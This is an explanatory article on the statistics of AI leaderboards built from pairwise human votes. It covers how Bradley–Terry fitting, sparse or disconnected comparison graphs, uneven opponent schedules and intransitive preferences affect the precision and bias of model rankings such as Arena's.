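# How sparse and non-random comparisons bias preference rankings of AI models

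## How do pairwise votes become a ranking of AI models?

Most requests that people make of AI language models have no answer key, so researchers and developers often rank models by preference. A person types a request, called a prompt, reads two models' answers side by side and votes for the better one. A statistical procedure turns many such votes into one score per model, and a leaderboard lists the models in order of score.

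The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later went by the name LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its main text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes, according to Arena (2026). Those models form 90,951 possible pairs, so an even spread would give each pair only about 102 votes, and the actual spread is far from even. The top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and the bottom one, StableLM Tuned Alpha 7B from 2023, have almost certainly never been compared directly.

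Developers also use votes like these to train reward models, which can score any single answer. They use those scores to train other models or to rank them, as Arena has done since July 2026 with its AutoEvals feature (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026).

### One battle, from prompt to leaderboard

Suppose a visitor to Arena asks for a short speech for a retiring colleague. The site picks two models and shows their answers without names. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site's founding paper, the visitor can vote for either answer, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models before deciding. One such comparison is called a battle. After the vote, the site reveals the names and draws two models afresh for the next battle. Visitors can also choose two models by name to compare, but Arena's *FAQ* explains that those votes don't count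 towards the ranking because a voter who knows the names may favour one model.

The ranking uses only one row of data from each battle, which records the two models and which one won. Arena computes scores for all models from the whole table of battles. A newly released model stays off the leaderboard until it has at least 1,000 votes, under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

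### Why not just count wins?

The obvious score is the share of battles that a model wins. It works when every model meets every other equally often. Here is an invented case in which they don't:

| Model | Results | Share of battles won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | won 60 of 100 against B | 60% | 1,311 |
| B | won 40 of 100 against A, 320 of 400 against C | 72% | 1,241 |
| C | won 80 of 400 against B | 20% | 1,000 |

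B has the highest win rate, 72%, even though it loses to A more often than not, because it had 400 battles against a weak opponent that A never faced. The last column corrects for this difference in opponents and ranks A first.

The correction uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor i a single score s_i and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

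P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one unit means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two units 88%.

The formula is easier to work with in odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain, a property that Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, use as one of several ways to derive the whole model. In the table, A's odds against B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and B's odds against C are 320 to 80, or 4. So A's odds against C have to be 6, which is a win chance of 86%. Not one battle between A and C stands behind that number. The formula fills the gap, and the number is only as good as the formula. (If it does hold, and all three pairs meet equally often, the raw win rates come out at 73% for A, 60% for B and 17% for C, and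 the problem disappears.)

With hundreds of models nobody can read the scores off a chain like this, because the votes along different chains disagree a little. Maximum-likelihood fitting settles the matter by choosing the scores that would have made the votes people actually cast as probable as possible. Write w_ij for the number of times i beat j. The fit looks for the scores that maximise

sum over all i and j of w_ij × log P(i beats j)

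A computer starts from equal scores and adjusts them until the sum stops rising. At that point, each model's predicted number of wins against the opponents it faced equals its actual number of wins. For B in the table, the formula predicts 40 wins against A and 320 against C, which add up to the 360 that B actually won. A model's score therefore depends on both its win total and the opponents it faced. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the group that launched the site, counts each tie as half a win and half a loss.

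*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) includes a real example in which one pair was also never compared. Tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, but none between versions 3 and 4. The strengths fitted to the other five pairs imply that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time. Bradley checked the model against the data and saw no reason to doubt it, but that check could only use the five pairs with results. The 62% therefore still depends on the assumption that the missing pair would have followed the same model as the others.

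### Elo points

Leaderboards usually report the scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. One unit of s, or one unit of log-odds, equals about 174 Elo points, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Arena also adds 1,000 to every score and correctly describes the whole rescaling as cosmetic.

| Lead in Elo points | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
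| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

In November 2026 the top two models on Arena had 1,527 and 1,520 points. A 7-point lead means voters would pick the leader in about 51 of 100 battles, which is a smaller advantage than a reader of leaderboards might guess.

Only the differences between scores affect the predictions. In the table of three models, C's score of 1,000 is an arbitrary starting point, and adding 500 to all three scores would not change any prediction. A high score is therefore not evidence that people like a model's answers. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can give identical preferences even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

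The scale takes its name from Arpad Elo, whose chess rating system uses the same win formula but updates ratings one game at a time:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one game can change a rating. With K at 20, beating an equal opponent earns 10 points, and beating one rated 400 points lower earns fewer than 2. Recent games count more than old ones, which suits chess players because they improve and decline. The same games in a different order also give different ratings.

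Arena first used this running update, but the ratings moved around too much. LMSYS therefore averaged them over 1,000 random reshufflings of the votes, and in December 2023 switched to a batch fit, the maximum-likelihood procedure above. A batch fit uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. It also assumes that a model never changes, which is reasonable for fixed model weights but less so for a commercial service that its owner can alter without notice.

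### What the ranking is supposed to estimate

In a comparison graph, each model is a point, and a link joins any two models that have met, with more weight the more battles they have had. In the three-model example, the graph is a line from A to B to C, so the votes compare A with C only through B. If B and C had never met, votes between A and B could not show where C ranks relative to either. Cattelan makes the same point about separate taste studies, which researchers can combine only if at least one item appears in both.

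The votes are a sample from the win matrix, the table of true probabilities that each model beats each other model under stated conditions. For 427 models, it has 90,951 separate entries, which a Bradley–Terry fit reduces to 426 score differences. This loses nothing if the true odds multiply as the formula requires, so that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. If they don't, for example because A usually beats B and B usually beats C but C is good at beating A, then no set of scores reproduces the win matrix, which statisticians call misspecification.

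Judging whether a ranking is wrong also requires a target to compare it with. The target is the ranking that unlimited votes would give under a stated mix of opponents, prompts and voters. Chiang and colleagues specify a mix of opponents in which every pair of models counts equally, and Arena weights its votes with that aim.

A published ranking can differ from its target because of variance or bias. Variance shrinks as votes accumulate: A's 60% win rate against B comes from 100 battles, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points, and 10,000 battles would cut that to about half a point. Bias remains even with unlimited votes. If every count in the three-model table were multiplied by a thousand, B's raw win rate would still be 72%, ahead of A's.

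The margins of error on a leaderboard cover only variance, not bias from an unrepresentative choice of opponents or prompts. In a sample ranking that LMArena's *Arena-Rank* prints to demonstrate the leaderboard's code, Grok 4 comes third with 1,093 points and a 95% confidence interval from 1,078 to 1,108. Arena converts such intervals into a "rank spread". A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals lie wholly above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Grok 4's spread runs from 2nd to 8th among the ten models in the sample, which is a wide range even before any such bias is considered.

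Arena ran into the difference early. When LMSYS ranked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 separately in 2023, the March version scored 1,201 and its June replacement scored 1,152. Voters may have preferred the older version, but LMSYS also suggested that the site's users might have changed since the summer, and that the comparison might be unfair because the March version had been retired before newer models arrived and so had never been compared with them. More votes on the June version could not have settled this. LMSYS put the March version back on the site, where it was also compared directly with its successor, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

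### Where the method comes from

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone started the statistics of paired comparisons in 1927 with a model for judgments about sensations and values. His model uses the normal curve where Bradley–Terry uses the logistic one, but in practice the two give very similar results. In a paper dated 1928 or 1929, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo set out to rate chess players in tournaments where not everyone had met equally often. He arrived at what is now the Bradley–Terry formula and fitted it by maximum likelihood. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* also credits Zermelo with a proof that when everyone meets equally often, the fitted scores put the players in the same order as their win totals, so fitting the model changes the order only when the schedule is uneven.

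Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently found the same model in 1952, in a paper whose title begins "Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs". A block is the set of items one judge examines together, and it is incomplete when it leaves some items out. Bradley's interest came from taste tests, where judges tire quickly and do better with a few samples at a time. A pair is the smallest block that allows a comparison.

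In a taste test, the experimenter decides who tastes what and can balance the pairs in advance. On Arena, that control is split among the platform, its visitors and the companies whose models it ranks.

Arena chooses which models to pair in each battle. In its first year, it deliberately gave more battles to pairs of similar strength. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allowed extra battles for new and leading public models. The policy also allowed Arena to retire older models, which are then not compared with models added later.

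Visitors choose the prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* notes that in a dataset of such battles, different pairs of models almost never face the same prompt. If one model gets mostly programming questions and another mostly requests for poems, their scores may differ for that reason alone.

Voters choose whether to take part, and they disagree, so a ranking can depend on who votes most. Bradley retells an example from the 1952 paper in which two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. Pork from the first diet won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one judge and 7 of 10 with the other. Pooling the votes puts that diet last. If the second judge had voted four times as often, in the same proportions, it would have come first.

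Finally, the public record omits some comparisons and submitted models. Some visitors read two answers and leave without voting. Chiang and colleagues removed conversations that mentioned a model or company name, since the name could reveal which model wrote an answer. Arena also lets developers test several unreleased variants of a model under code names, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. The public leaderboard lists only models that the public can use or soon will be able to use.

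## How sparse can the comparisons be before the ranking fails?

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true, so that each AI model has one fixed score and the prompt, voter and date make no difference. Missing comparisons alone can still make the ranking fail, either because the votes don't determine some score or because they leave it too uncertain to be useful.

### When the votes determine no ranking

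The maximum-likelihood fit has a single finite answer only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, at least one model in each group has beaten a model in the other. The condition goes back to Zermelo, and L. R. Ford proved it in 1957.

If no model in one group has been compared with a model in the other, the comparison graph is disconnected, and all the scores in one group can shift together without making the votes any less probable. If the groups have been compared but one group won every time, widening the gap between their scores always makes the recorded wins more probable, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

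One unbeaten model is enough to cause this, because it forms a group of one that nobody has beaten. So is one model without a win. (On Arena a single tie would repair either case, since the fit counts it as half a win for each side.)

The condition fails easily when each model has few battles. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) reported 54 matches of a war game between 15 language models, so at least 51 of the 105 possible pairs never met. Some models played only three matches, and a model has a one-in-four chance of winning all three or losing all three if the games are evenly matched and none is drawn. Ricci ranked the models by points per match but called the ranking only indicative because the models had faced different opponents.

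Software may print a ranking anyway. When one group has won every battle against the other, the fitting program keeps widening the gap between them, more and more slowly, until the improvement falls below some threshold or the program reaches its step limit, so the printed gap depends on the stopping rule. When two groups have never met, every vote raises one score and lowers another in the same group by the same amount. Each group's average therefore stays at the common starting score, and the ranking treats the groups as equally good on average. If one group held models from 2023 and the other held models from 2026, the best old model would appear near the best new one.

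### Scores for unbeaten teams

This problem is common in American football because teams play so few games. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives the 2008 National Football League season as an example. Each of the 32 teams met only 13 others and the Detroit Lions won no games, so no finite set of scores fitted the results best. Comparisons are even sparser in college football, which has hundreds of teams.

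Mease's 2003 method for ranking college teams adds a penalty to the fit that has the same effect as giving each team one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary average team. Mease used Thurstone's normal curve, but the idea carries over to Bradley–Terry. Suppose a team has won all 12 of its games against average opponents. The two imaginary games make its record 13 to 1, which puts it 446 Elo points above average. If each imaginary game counted only half, the record would be 12.5 to 0.5 and the lead would be 559 points. The 12 wins show that the team is good, but the size of its lead depends on the penalty.

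Yan gives an example with four teams. Teams 1 and 2 have played each other, teams 3 and 4 have played each other, and the only game between the two pairs was team 1's win over team 4. Yan's penalty adds a small number of wins, ε, to both sides of every pair that has played.

| ε | Fitted odds of team 1 beating team 4 | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,001 to 1 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 11 to 1 | 417 |
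| 0.5 | 3 to 1 | 191 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 70 |

All four rows come from the same results, and the order of the teams stays the same in this example. An earlier penalty by Conner and Grant also adds ε to pairs that have never met. With that penalty, team 2 ranks above team 4 when ε is 0.1 but below it when ε is 0.5.

A Bayesian prior has much the same effect. It is a probability distribution for the scores that the analyst chooses before seeing any votes, often a bell curve centred on zero, and it pulls extreme scores towards the centre. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, recommend priors for sparse comparison graphs. They also cite a list of requirements for a reasonable prior, such as treating all items alike and treating wins and losses symmetrically. Independent bell curves meet every requirement.

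Such a prior also produces a ranking when the graph is in two pieces, by centring both pieces on zero, although no vote supports that. Yan's penalty has no unique solution in this case, which is arguably better because the analyst has to notice the gap in the data.

None of this matters much for a model with many wins and many losses. Adding one win and one loss to a record of 700 to 300 would change the implied gap by less than half a point.

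### From votes to margins of error

Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes makes an unbeaten model unlikely. For a large leaderboard, the more practical problem is how precisely each gap between models can be estimated when the battles connect all the models but cover the pairs unevenly.

Start with one pair. Model i beats model j with probability p_ij, and they have met n_ij times, with w_ij wins for i and w_ji for j. Their battles contribute this to the log-likelihood:

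w_ij × log p_ij + w_ji × log(1 − p_ij)

Differentiating once with respect to the score gap gives w_ij − n_ij p_ij, the actual wins minus the predicted wins. Differentiating again and changing the sign gives

c_ij = n_ij × p_ij × (1 − p_ij)

c_ij measures how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak, and so how much information the votes carry about the gap. The variance of the estimated gap is about 1/c_ij. For two equal models with 100 votes, c_ij is 25, so the variance is 0.04 and the standard error is its square root, 0.2 log-odds or about 35 Elo points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard error for even battles as about 347 Elo points divided by the square root of the number of votes.

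A vote carries less information when one model is much stronger than the other. If one model leads by 400 points, p(1 − p) is 0.083 instead of 0.25, so three votes on that pair provide about as much information as one vote between equal models. This is one argument for pairing models of similar strength.

For all the models together, the same quantities form an information matrix, L. The entry for two different models is −c_ij, and each diagonal entry is the sum of c_ij over that model's opponents. Mathematicians call a matrix of this form a graph Laplacian. Here the graph is the comparison graph, with c_ij as the weight of each link. L has no ordinary inverse, because adding a constant to every score changes nothing, but a substitute called the pseudo-inverse, L⁺, does the same work:

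variance of the estimated gap between i and j ≈ L⁺_ii + L⁺_jj − 2L⁺_ij

If every link is treated as an electrical resistor with resistance 1/c_ij, the variance of the estimated gap between i and j equals the resistance of the whole network between them, known as the effective resistance.

The variances of estimated gaps between models combine like electrical resistances. Along a chain of models, the gap between the two ends is the sum of separately estimated gaps, so their variances add, like resistors in series. If two separate routes join the same two models, the best average of the two routes' estimates has a precision (one divided by the variance) equal to the sum of their precisions, just as the conductances of parallel resistors add.

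In the earlier example of A, B and C, A and C never met. A won 60 of 100 battles against B, which gives a variance of 1/(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 0.042. B won 320 of 400 against C, which gives 0.016. The total is 0.057, so the estimated gap of 311 points between A and C has a standard error of 42 points. A 95% interval for A's chance of beating C runs from about 79% to 91%.

### Eight models and 2,800 votes

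Suppose eight models are nearly equal in strength and a platform can collect 2,800 votes. If it gives each of the 28 pairs 100 votes, every link has a weight of 25. Any two models have one direct link and six routes through a third model. Each route has two links in series, so its weight is 12.5. By symmetry, the links among the other six models make no difference. The total weight between the two models is therefore 25 + 6 × 12.5 = 100, which gives the estimated gap a variance of 0.01 and a standard error of about 17 points. Three-quarters of the information about the gap comes from the two models' battles with the other six.

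Now suppose the platform arranges the models in a chain, with 400 votes on each of the seven links. Each link has a variance of 0.01, so the gap between neighbours is measured as precisely as before. The seven variances add up to 0.07 for the gap between the two end models, which gives it a standard error of 46 points.

| Design | Pairs that meet | Smallest standard error | Largest standard error |
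|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair, 100 votes each | 28 | 17 | 17 |
| One model meets each of the others, 400 votes each | 7 | 17 | 25 |
| Ring, 350 votes per link | 8 | 17 | 26 |
| Chain, 400 votes per link | 7 | 17 | 46 |
| Two groups of four, with 10 votes between the groups | 13 | 16 | 112 |

The second design compares each of the other models only with an anchor model. It has as many links as the chain and a quarter as many as the full design, but its worst standard error is 25 points, compared with 46 for the chain. Joining the ends of the chain to make a ring cuts the chain's worst error to 26 points.

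In the last design, the platform collects 2,790 votes within the groups and only 10 between them. Those 10 votes have a total weight of 2.5, so the estimated gap between any two models in different groups has a variance of at least 0.4 and a standard error of at least 110 points. A million more votes within the groups would not reduce that minimum. The platform would need about 400 votes between the groups to lower the minimum standard error to 17 points. With only 10, the ranking can also fail completely. If the models in one group were all 400 points stronger than those in the other, they would win all 10 battles 39% of the time, and then no finite scores would exist.

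A list with one margin of error per model cannot show this pattern. In the two-group design, each model's score, measured from the average of all eight models, has a standard error of about 55 points. Nearly all of that comes from uncertainty about where the whole group belongs, which is shared by every model in the group. A reader who treated the errors as independent would calculate a standard error of about 78 points for the gap between any two models. The correct figure is 16 points for two models in the same group and at least 110 for two in different groups.

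In a real example from Cattelan, 303 students in Vienna compared six universities. St. Gallen led Milan by 0.085 on the fitted scale, and the two scores had standard errors of 0.043 and 0.044. The lead is 1.4 standard errors if the errors are treated as independent. But the errors tend to move together, and the lead is 2.0 standard errors once that is taken into account, enough to count as evidence of a difference. Comparing two models on a leaderboard likewise requires the standard error of the gap between their scores, which can't be calculated from their separate margins alone.

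### Larger graphs

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows how the shape of the graph affects error as the number of models grows. The paper assumes a connected graph and scores within a fixed range, and adds up the squared errors of all the scores. With d models and n votes, the worst-case total is proportional to d²/n if every pair meets. The same is true for an anchor design and for an expander, a graph in which each model meets only a few opponents but no large group is nearly cut off. For a chain, a ring or two dense groups joined by one link, the total is between d³/n and d⁴/n.

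The difference becomes large on a leaderboard the size of Arena's. If its 9.24 million votes were spread evenly over all pairs of 427 near-equal models, the gap between any two models would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the models were compared in a chain with the same number of votes, the gap between the two ends would have a standard error of about 49 points.

Shah and colleagues also tested five graph shapes with paid online workers. The workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between cities, and 140 people were randomly assigned to the shapes for each task. These questions have known answers, so the error was measurable. The full design generally did best and the chain worst, as the theory predicts.

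A better fitting method would not help much. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) proved in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that once each linked pair has enough votes, the best achievable error grows with the square root of the graph's resistance, up to logarithmic factors.

To rank all the models, a platform that picks pairs at random needs the average number of opponents per model to exceed roughly the natural logarithm of the number of models, which is about six for 427 models. At an average of six opponents, about one model would have none. At an average of ten, the chance that at least one model has none is about 2%, and the platform would be using about 2% of the possible pairs.

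Theorists have gradually shown that fitting works on graphs nearly this sparse. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) review the results in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. In 1999, Simons and Yao proved that the fit recovers all the scores at once as the number of competitors grows, if every pair is compared. Yan, Yang and Xu extended this in 2012 to some densely connected graphs with missing pairs. Chen, Gao and Zhang later extended it to random graphs whose density is only a constant factor above the level at which models start to become disconnected from the rest.

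Those random graphs gave every pair the same chance of meeting, which no real leaderboard does. Han and colleagues dropped that requirement. Their bound on the error in any gap has two parts, up to constants that depend on the range of the scores:

√(R_ij × log d) + (log d)² / λ₂

R_ij is the effective resistance between the two models. λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, with each link weighted by its number of battles, and it is small when only a few battles connect large groups of models. If pairs are chosen at random, the result still holds when some pairs are far more likely to meet than others, as long as even the least likely pair has some minimum chance. A platform that retires old models gives many pairs no chance of meeting, so it has to rely on the general bound and examine its actual comparison graph.

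### A bias that extra opponents do not remove

Maximum likelihood also tends to exaggerate gaps when votes are few. For a single pair with n votes and a true win probability p, the average exaggeration is about (2p − 1)/(2np(1 − p)) log-odds. With 100 votes and a true win rate of 80%, this is 3 Elo points, which is small compared with the standard error of 43. Firth designed his 1993 correction to reduce this bias, and Cattelan recommends it as another way to get finite scores for unbeaten players.

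The bias matters more when two models are connected through many others that have few votes each. Han and colleagues analyse two models that are never compared directly but are each compared with the same m intermediaries, with L votes per pair. One model beats each intermediary two-thirds of the time and the other does so one-third of the time, so the true gap is 241 Elo points. The random error in the estimated gap is about 3/√(mL) log-odds, which shrinks as intermediaries are added. The bias exaggerates the gap by about 3/(4L) log-odds regardless of the number of intermediaries.

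With 10 votes per link and 1,000 intermediaries, the standard error is about 5 points and the bias about 13, so a 95% confidence interval would contain the true gap only about 30% of the time. Each new intermediary adds a little evidence, but its own score rests on only 20 votes, and errors in those scores shift the estimated gap in the same direction on average. Raising the number of votes per link to 100 reduces the bias to about 1 point.

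In this example, the bias widens the gap between models that are already in the right order, so the order stays correct. The bias could reverse two closely matched models if one had been compared with many opponents a few times each and the other with a few opponents many times each. Arena averages about 102 votes per possible pair, but many of the compared pairs must have far fewer.

### A simulated failure

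Singh and colleagues simulated a leaderboard with a sparse comparison graph. They gave seven models true ratings of 1,450, 1,390, 1,250, 1,200, 1,150, 1,101 and 1,000, generated 2,000 battles from those ratings, and fitted the results with Arena's published code. The fitted order was correct when every pair could meet, but when they restricted which pairs could meet, the top three models kept their places and the other four were all misplaced.

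The paper calls the restricted graph "disconnected" in some places and "sparse" in others, but the two conditions lead to different errors. If the graph is disconnected, the votes do not determine how models in one piece rank against models in another, so a wrong order between them is an artefact of the software. If the graph is sparse but connected, the errors should mostly be noise that more battles would reduce.

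A rough calculation suggests that the comparison graph was disconnected, or that some of its links had very few battles or joined badly mismatched models. The top two models faced each other in 437 of the 2,000 battles, and connecting all seven models takes at least five more links. If five links had split the remaining 1,563 battles evenly, the estimated gap between two linked models of similar strength would have had a standard error of about 20 points. For a gap spanning all five links, the standard error would have been about 44 points. The weakest model was 101 points behind its nearest rival, so chance would rarely have moved it out of last place.

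The result also comes from only one run per graph, so it shows that a ranking can go wrong in this way but not how often. Estimating the frequency would take many runs with fresh battles, and separating noise from bias would also take runs with more battles.

Singh and colleagues ran the simulation because they found that 205 of Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped receiving battles by spring 2025, and they warned that such removals could split the graph. But retiring a model does not delete its old votes. A new model stays connected to a retired one as long as a chain of past battles joins them and, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

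If the Bradley–Terry model held, such a chain could be long without doing much harm. A bottleneck of 10,000 votes between near-equal models adds about 3.5 points of standard error, and ten in a row add about 11. That is small compared with the several hundred points one would expect between a model from 2023 and one from 2026, though it could easily hide a 7-point lead. In a connected graph, then, sparsity mainly reduces precision, and a platform can recover it by collecting more votes on the links with the fewest.

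## When does the choice of opponents change the ranking itself?

If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true, uneven battle counts mostly make the scores less precise. If no single set of scores reproduces the win matrix, the fitted scores also depend on the battle counts, and collecting more votes in the same proportions does not remove that dependence.

Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to model i's score to zero gives the condition that its predicted wins equal its actual wins:

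sum over j of n_ij × (p_ij − predicted p_ij) = 0

Here p_ij is the fraction of the n_ij battles between models i and j that i won. It converges to i's true probability of beating j as votes accumulate.

When Bradley–Terry holds, the true scores make the prediction error zero for every pair, so the number of battles per pair doesn't affect the fitted scores. Otherwise, some errors remain whatever the scores are. The fit only makes each model's errors cancel in a sum weighted by the number of battles, so an error on a pair with eight times as many battles counts eight times as much.

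### A cycle of three models

Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If all three pairs meet equally often, the three models tie by symmetry.

Now suppose 80% of battles are A against B and each of the other two pairs gets 10%. C meets its two opponents equally often and wins half its battles overall, so its score has to lie exactly halfway between theirs. Call the distance from A to C d, so that A leads B by 2d. With σ(x) standing for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the condition for A is

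0.8 × (0.6 − σ(2d)) + 0.1 × (0.4 − σ(d)) = 0

which simplifies to 0.8σ(2d) + 0.1σ(d) = 0.52. The solution is d = 0.166, or 28.9 Elo points. (Replacing the curve σ with a straight line gives 28.6, so the exact shape of the curve hardly matters here.)

| Share of battles (A–B, B–C, C–A) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | +29 | −29 | 0 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0 | +29 | −29 |
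| 10%, 10%, 80% | −29 | 0 | +29 |

The win matrix is the same in all four rows, yet any of the three models can come first. In the second row, the fit gives A a 58% chance of beating B, close to the true 60%, but a 54% chance of beating C, when the true chance is 40%. The error for A against C is eight times as large because that pair has an eighth as many battles as A and B.

Confidence intervals would not reveal this bias, because with a million votes, A's lead over C would have a standard error of less than one point. A less lopsided schedule, with a split of 40%, 30% and 30%, still puts A 13 points above B and 6 above C, which is nearly the gap between Arena's top two models.

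The distortion is largest when two models are never compared. If A and C have no battles, the fit adds the two 60% results and puts A 141 points above C. That gap implies that A has a 69% chance of beating C, even though C would win most of their battles.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved the general result for Elo ratings, whose long-run values solve the same equation. Their proof uses schedules in which only one route of battles joins any two players. The rating gap between two players is then the sum of the log-odds along that route. If two possible routes have different sums, the ratings depend on which route the schedule contains. Ratings are therefore independent of the schedule only if all routes between the same two players have the same sum of true log-odds, which is the Bradley–Terry assumption. They also proved that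 any connected schedule has exactly one solution, so the software always converges and nothing in its output looks wrong.

### A reversal without a cycle

The choice of opponents can change the ranking even when there are no cycles. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives an example with five players in which every player does at least as well as the next one down against every opponent, so the true order is beyond dispute. Only four pairs meet, equally often: 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, and 3 and 5.

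| Player | True average win rate against the other four | Win rate under the schedule | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 952 |
| 2 | 57.5% | 35.5% | 154 |
| 3 | 50% | 99% | 798 |
| 4 | 30.5% | 40.5% | 7 |
| 5 | 13% | 25% | 0 |

Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, yet the fit puts player 3 ahead by 644 points. Player 3 plays only player 5 and beats it 99% of the time. Player 2 would also beat player 5 99% of the time, but the two never play. Player 2's score instead depends on its 70% win rate against player 4 and player 4's 51% win rate against player 5, which together imply that player 2 has only a 71% chance of beating player 5.

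Tang and colleagues also simulated 10,000 games from this schedule and calculated intervals as Chatbot Arena did. The intervals for players 2 and 3 were hundreds of points apart and in the wrong order. Win rates of 99% are rare between leading AI models, so a real reversal would be much smaller. But it could arise in the same way whenever two models meet different opponents.

### Average win rates or fitted scores?

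A balanced schedule avoids this reversal. Zermelo's result that equal schedules rank players by their win totals holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. Under a balanced schedule, the condition for each model is that its average win rate equals the average of σ(s_i − s_j) over its opponents. If each model also gets an imaginary even match against itself, the average of σ becomes the same increasing function of s_i for every model, so a higher average win rate always means a higher score. Tang and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which some models play more than others but opponents are otherwise paired at random.

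A balanced ranking therefore orders AI models by their average win rate against the pool, even when the statistical model behind it is misspecified. Voting theorists call this kind of average a Borda score.

Even when every pair meets equally often, the ranking depends on which models are in the pool. In the three-model cycle with equal counts, all three models tie. If an exact copy of B is added, A has two opponents it usually beats, and C has two it usually loses to. With all six pairs meeting equally often, A's average win rate is 53%, B's and its copy's are 50%, and C's is 47%. A's fitted score is now 17 points above B's and 35 above C's, although no model has changed. A developer that enters several similar models can therefore change how its rivals rank relative to one another.

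Raw win rates are misleading when some models face stronger opponents than others, as happens on Arena. In the votes that Tang and colleagues analysed, the scores of the two models in a battle had a correlation of 0.37, so strong models tended to face other strong models.

Gu and Koenker (2021), in *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested the effect of opponent choice in a simulation with 100 players and between 1,000 and 100,000 matches. Borda scores recovered the true order about as well as a Bradley–Terry fit when players were paired at random, but failed badly when players faced opponents of similar ability, because nearly everyone then won about half the time.

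They also found large differences in real data. They ranked 86 statistics and economics journals, treating each citation as a win for the cited journal. The *Annals of Probability* came 3rd by Bradley–Terry and 13th by Borda score, while the *American Economic Review* came 6th by Bradley–Terry and 1st by Borda score. Journals have no true order to check against, so these figures show only that the methods produce different rankings.

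The simulation favours Bradley–Terry because the matches came from a Bradley–Terry model. In the five-player example, both methods go wrong. The raw win rates put player 4 above player 2 as well as exaggerating player 3, and the fit corrects only the first of these mistakes. Fitted scores adjust for the strength of opponents only as far as one number per opponent describes it. They are still the safer choice of the two on an uneven schedule. A third option is to calculate each pair's win rate and give all pairs equal weight, but that requires every pair to have met. (Inverse-probability weighting of the votes aims at the same balance.)

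### Measuring the misfit

A goodness-of-fit test compares each pair's actual win rate with the fitted one. Writing q_ij for the fitted chance that i beats j, the usual statistic is

sum over pairs of n_ij × (p_ij − q_ij)² / (q_ij × (1 − q_ij))

If Bradley–Terry holds and each pair has enough votes, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of pairs that have met, minus the number of models, plus one. In the three-model cycle with 1,000 battles split 80/10/10, the statistic is about 17 with one degree of freedom. It would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time, so the test would detect this cycle easily.

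The test gives a verdict on the model but does not describe the misfit. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, offer a fuller diagnosis, now known as HodgeRank. Applied to win rates, it starts from the log-odds of each pair, Y_ij, and finds the scores that minimise

sum over pairs of n_ij × (Y_ij − (s_i − s_j))²

This splits the log-odds into a part that one set of scores explains and a remainder made up of cycles among the models. The remainder's share of the total squared size measures how far the data are from a single scale. The share is 100% in the three-model cycle with equal counts and 0% if Bradley–Terry fits perfectly. When every pair has equal weight, each model's score is its average log-odds against the others, which is another score related to the Borda score.

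Jiang and colleagues then divide the remainder into cycles among three items and cycles that appear only around longer loops. They suggest that if most of the remainder lies in the three-item cycles, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable but the broad order can still be sound. In their example, gourmets' combined preferences might form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, even though nearly all of them prefer truffles to any of the three. A ranking of AI models could likewise separate strong models from weak ones even if its order within the top five is arbitrary.

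Sampling noise also creates cycles. An analyst can account for this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, repeatedly simulating votes from the fitted scores, and checking whether the real data are more cyclic than the simulations.

Both methods need loops in the comparison graph. The five-player example compares only four pairs, so it has no loops and zero degrees of freedom. The fitted scores therefore reproduce all four observed win rates exactly, and both methods show a perfect fit even though the ranking is wrong.

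### Do comparisons of AI models fit one scale?

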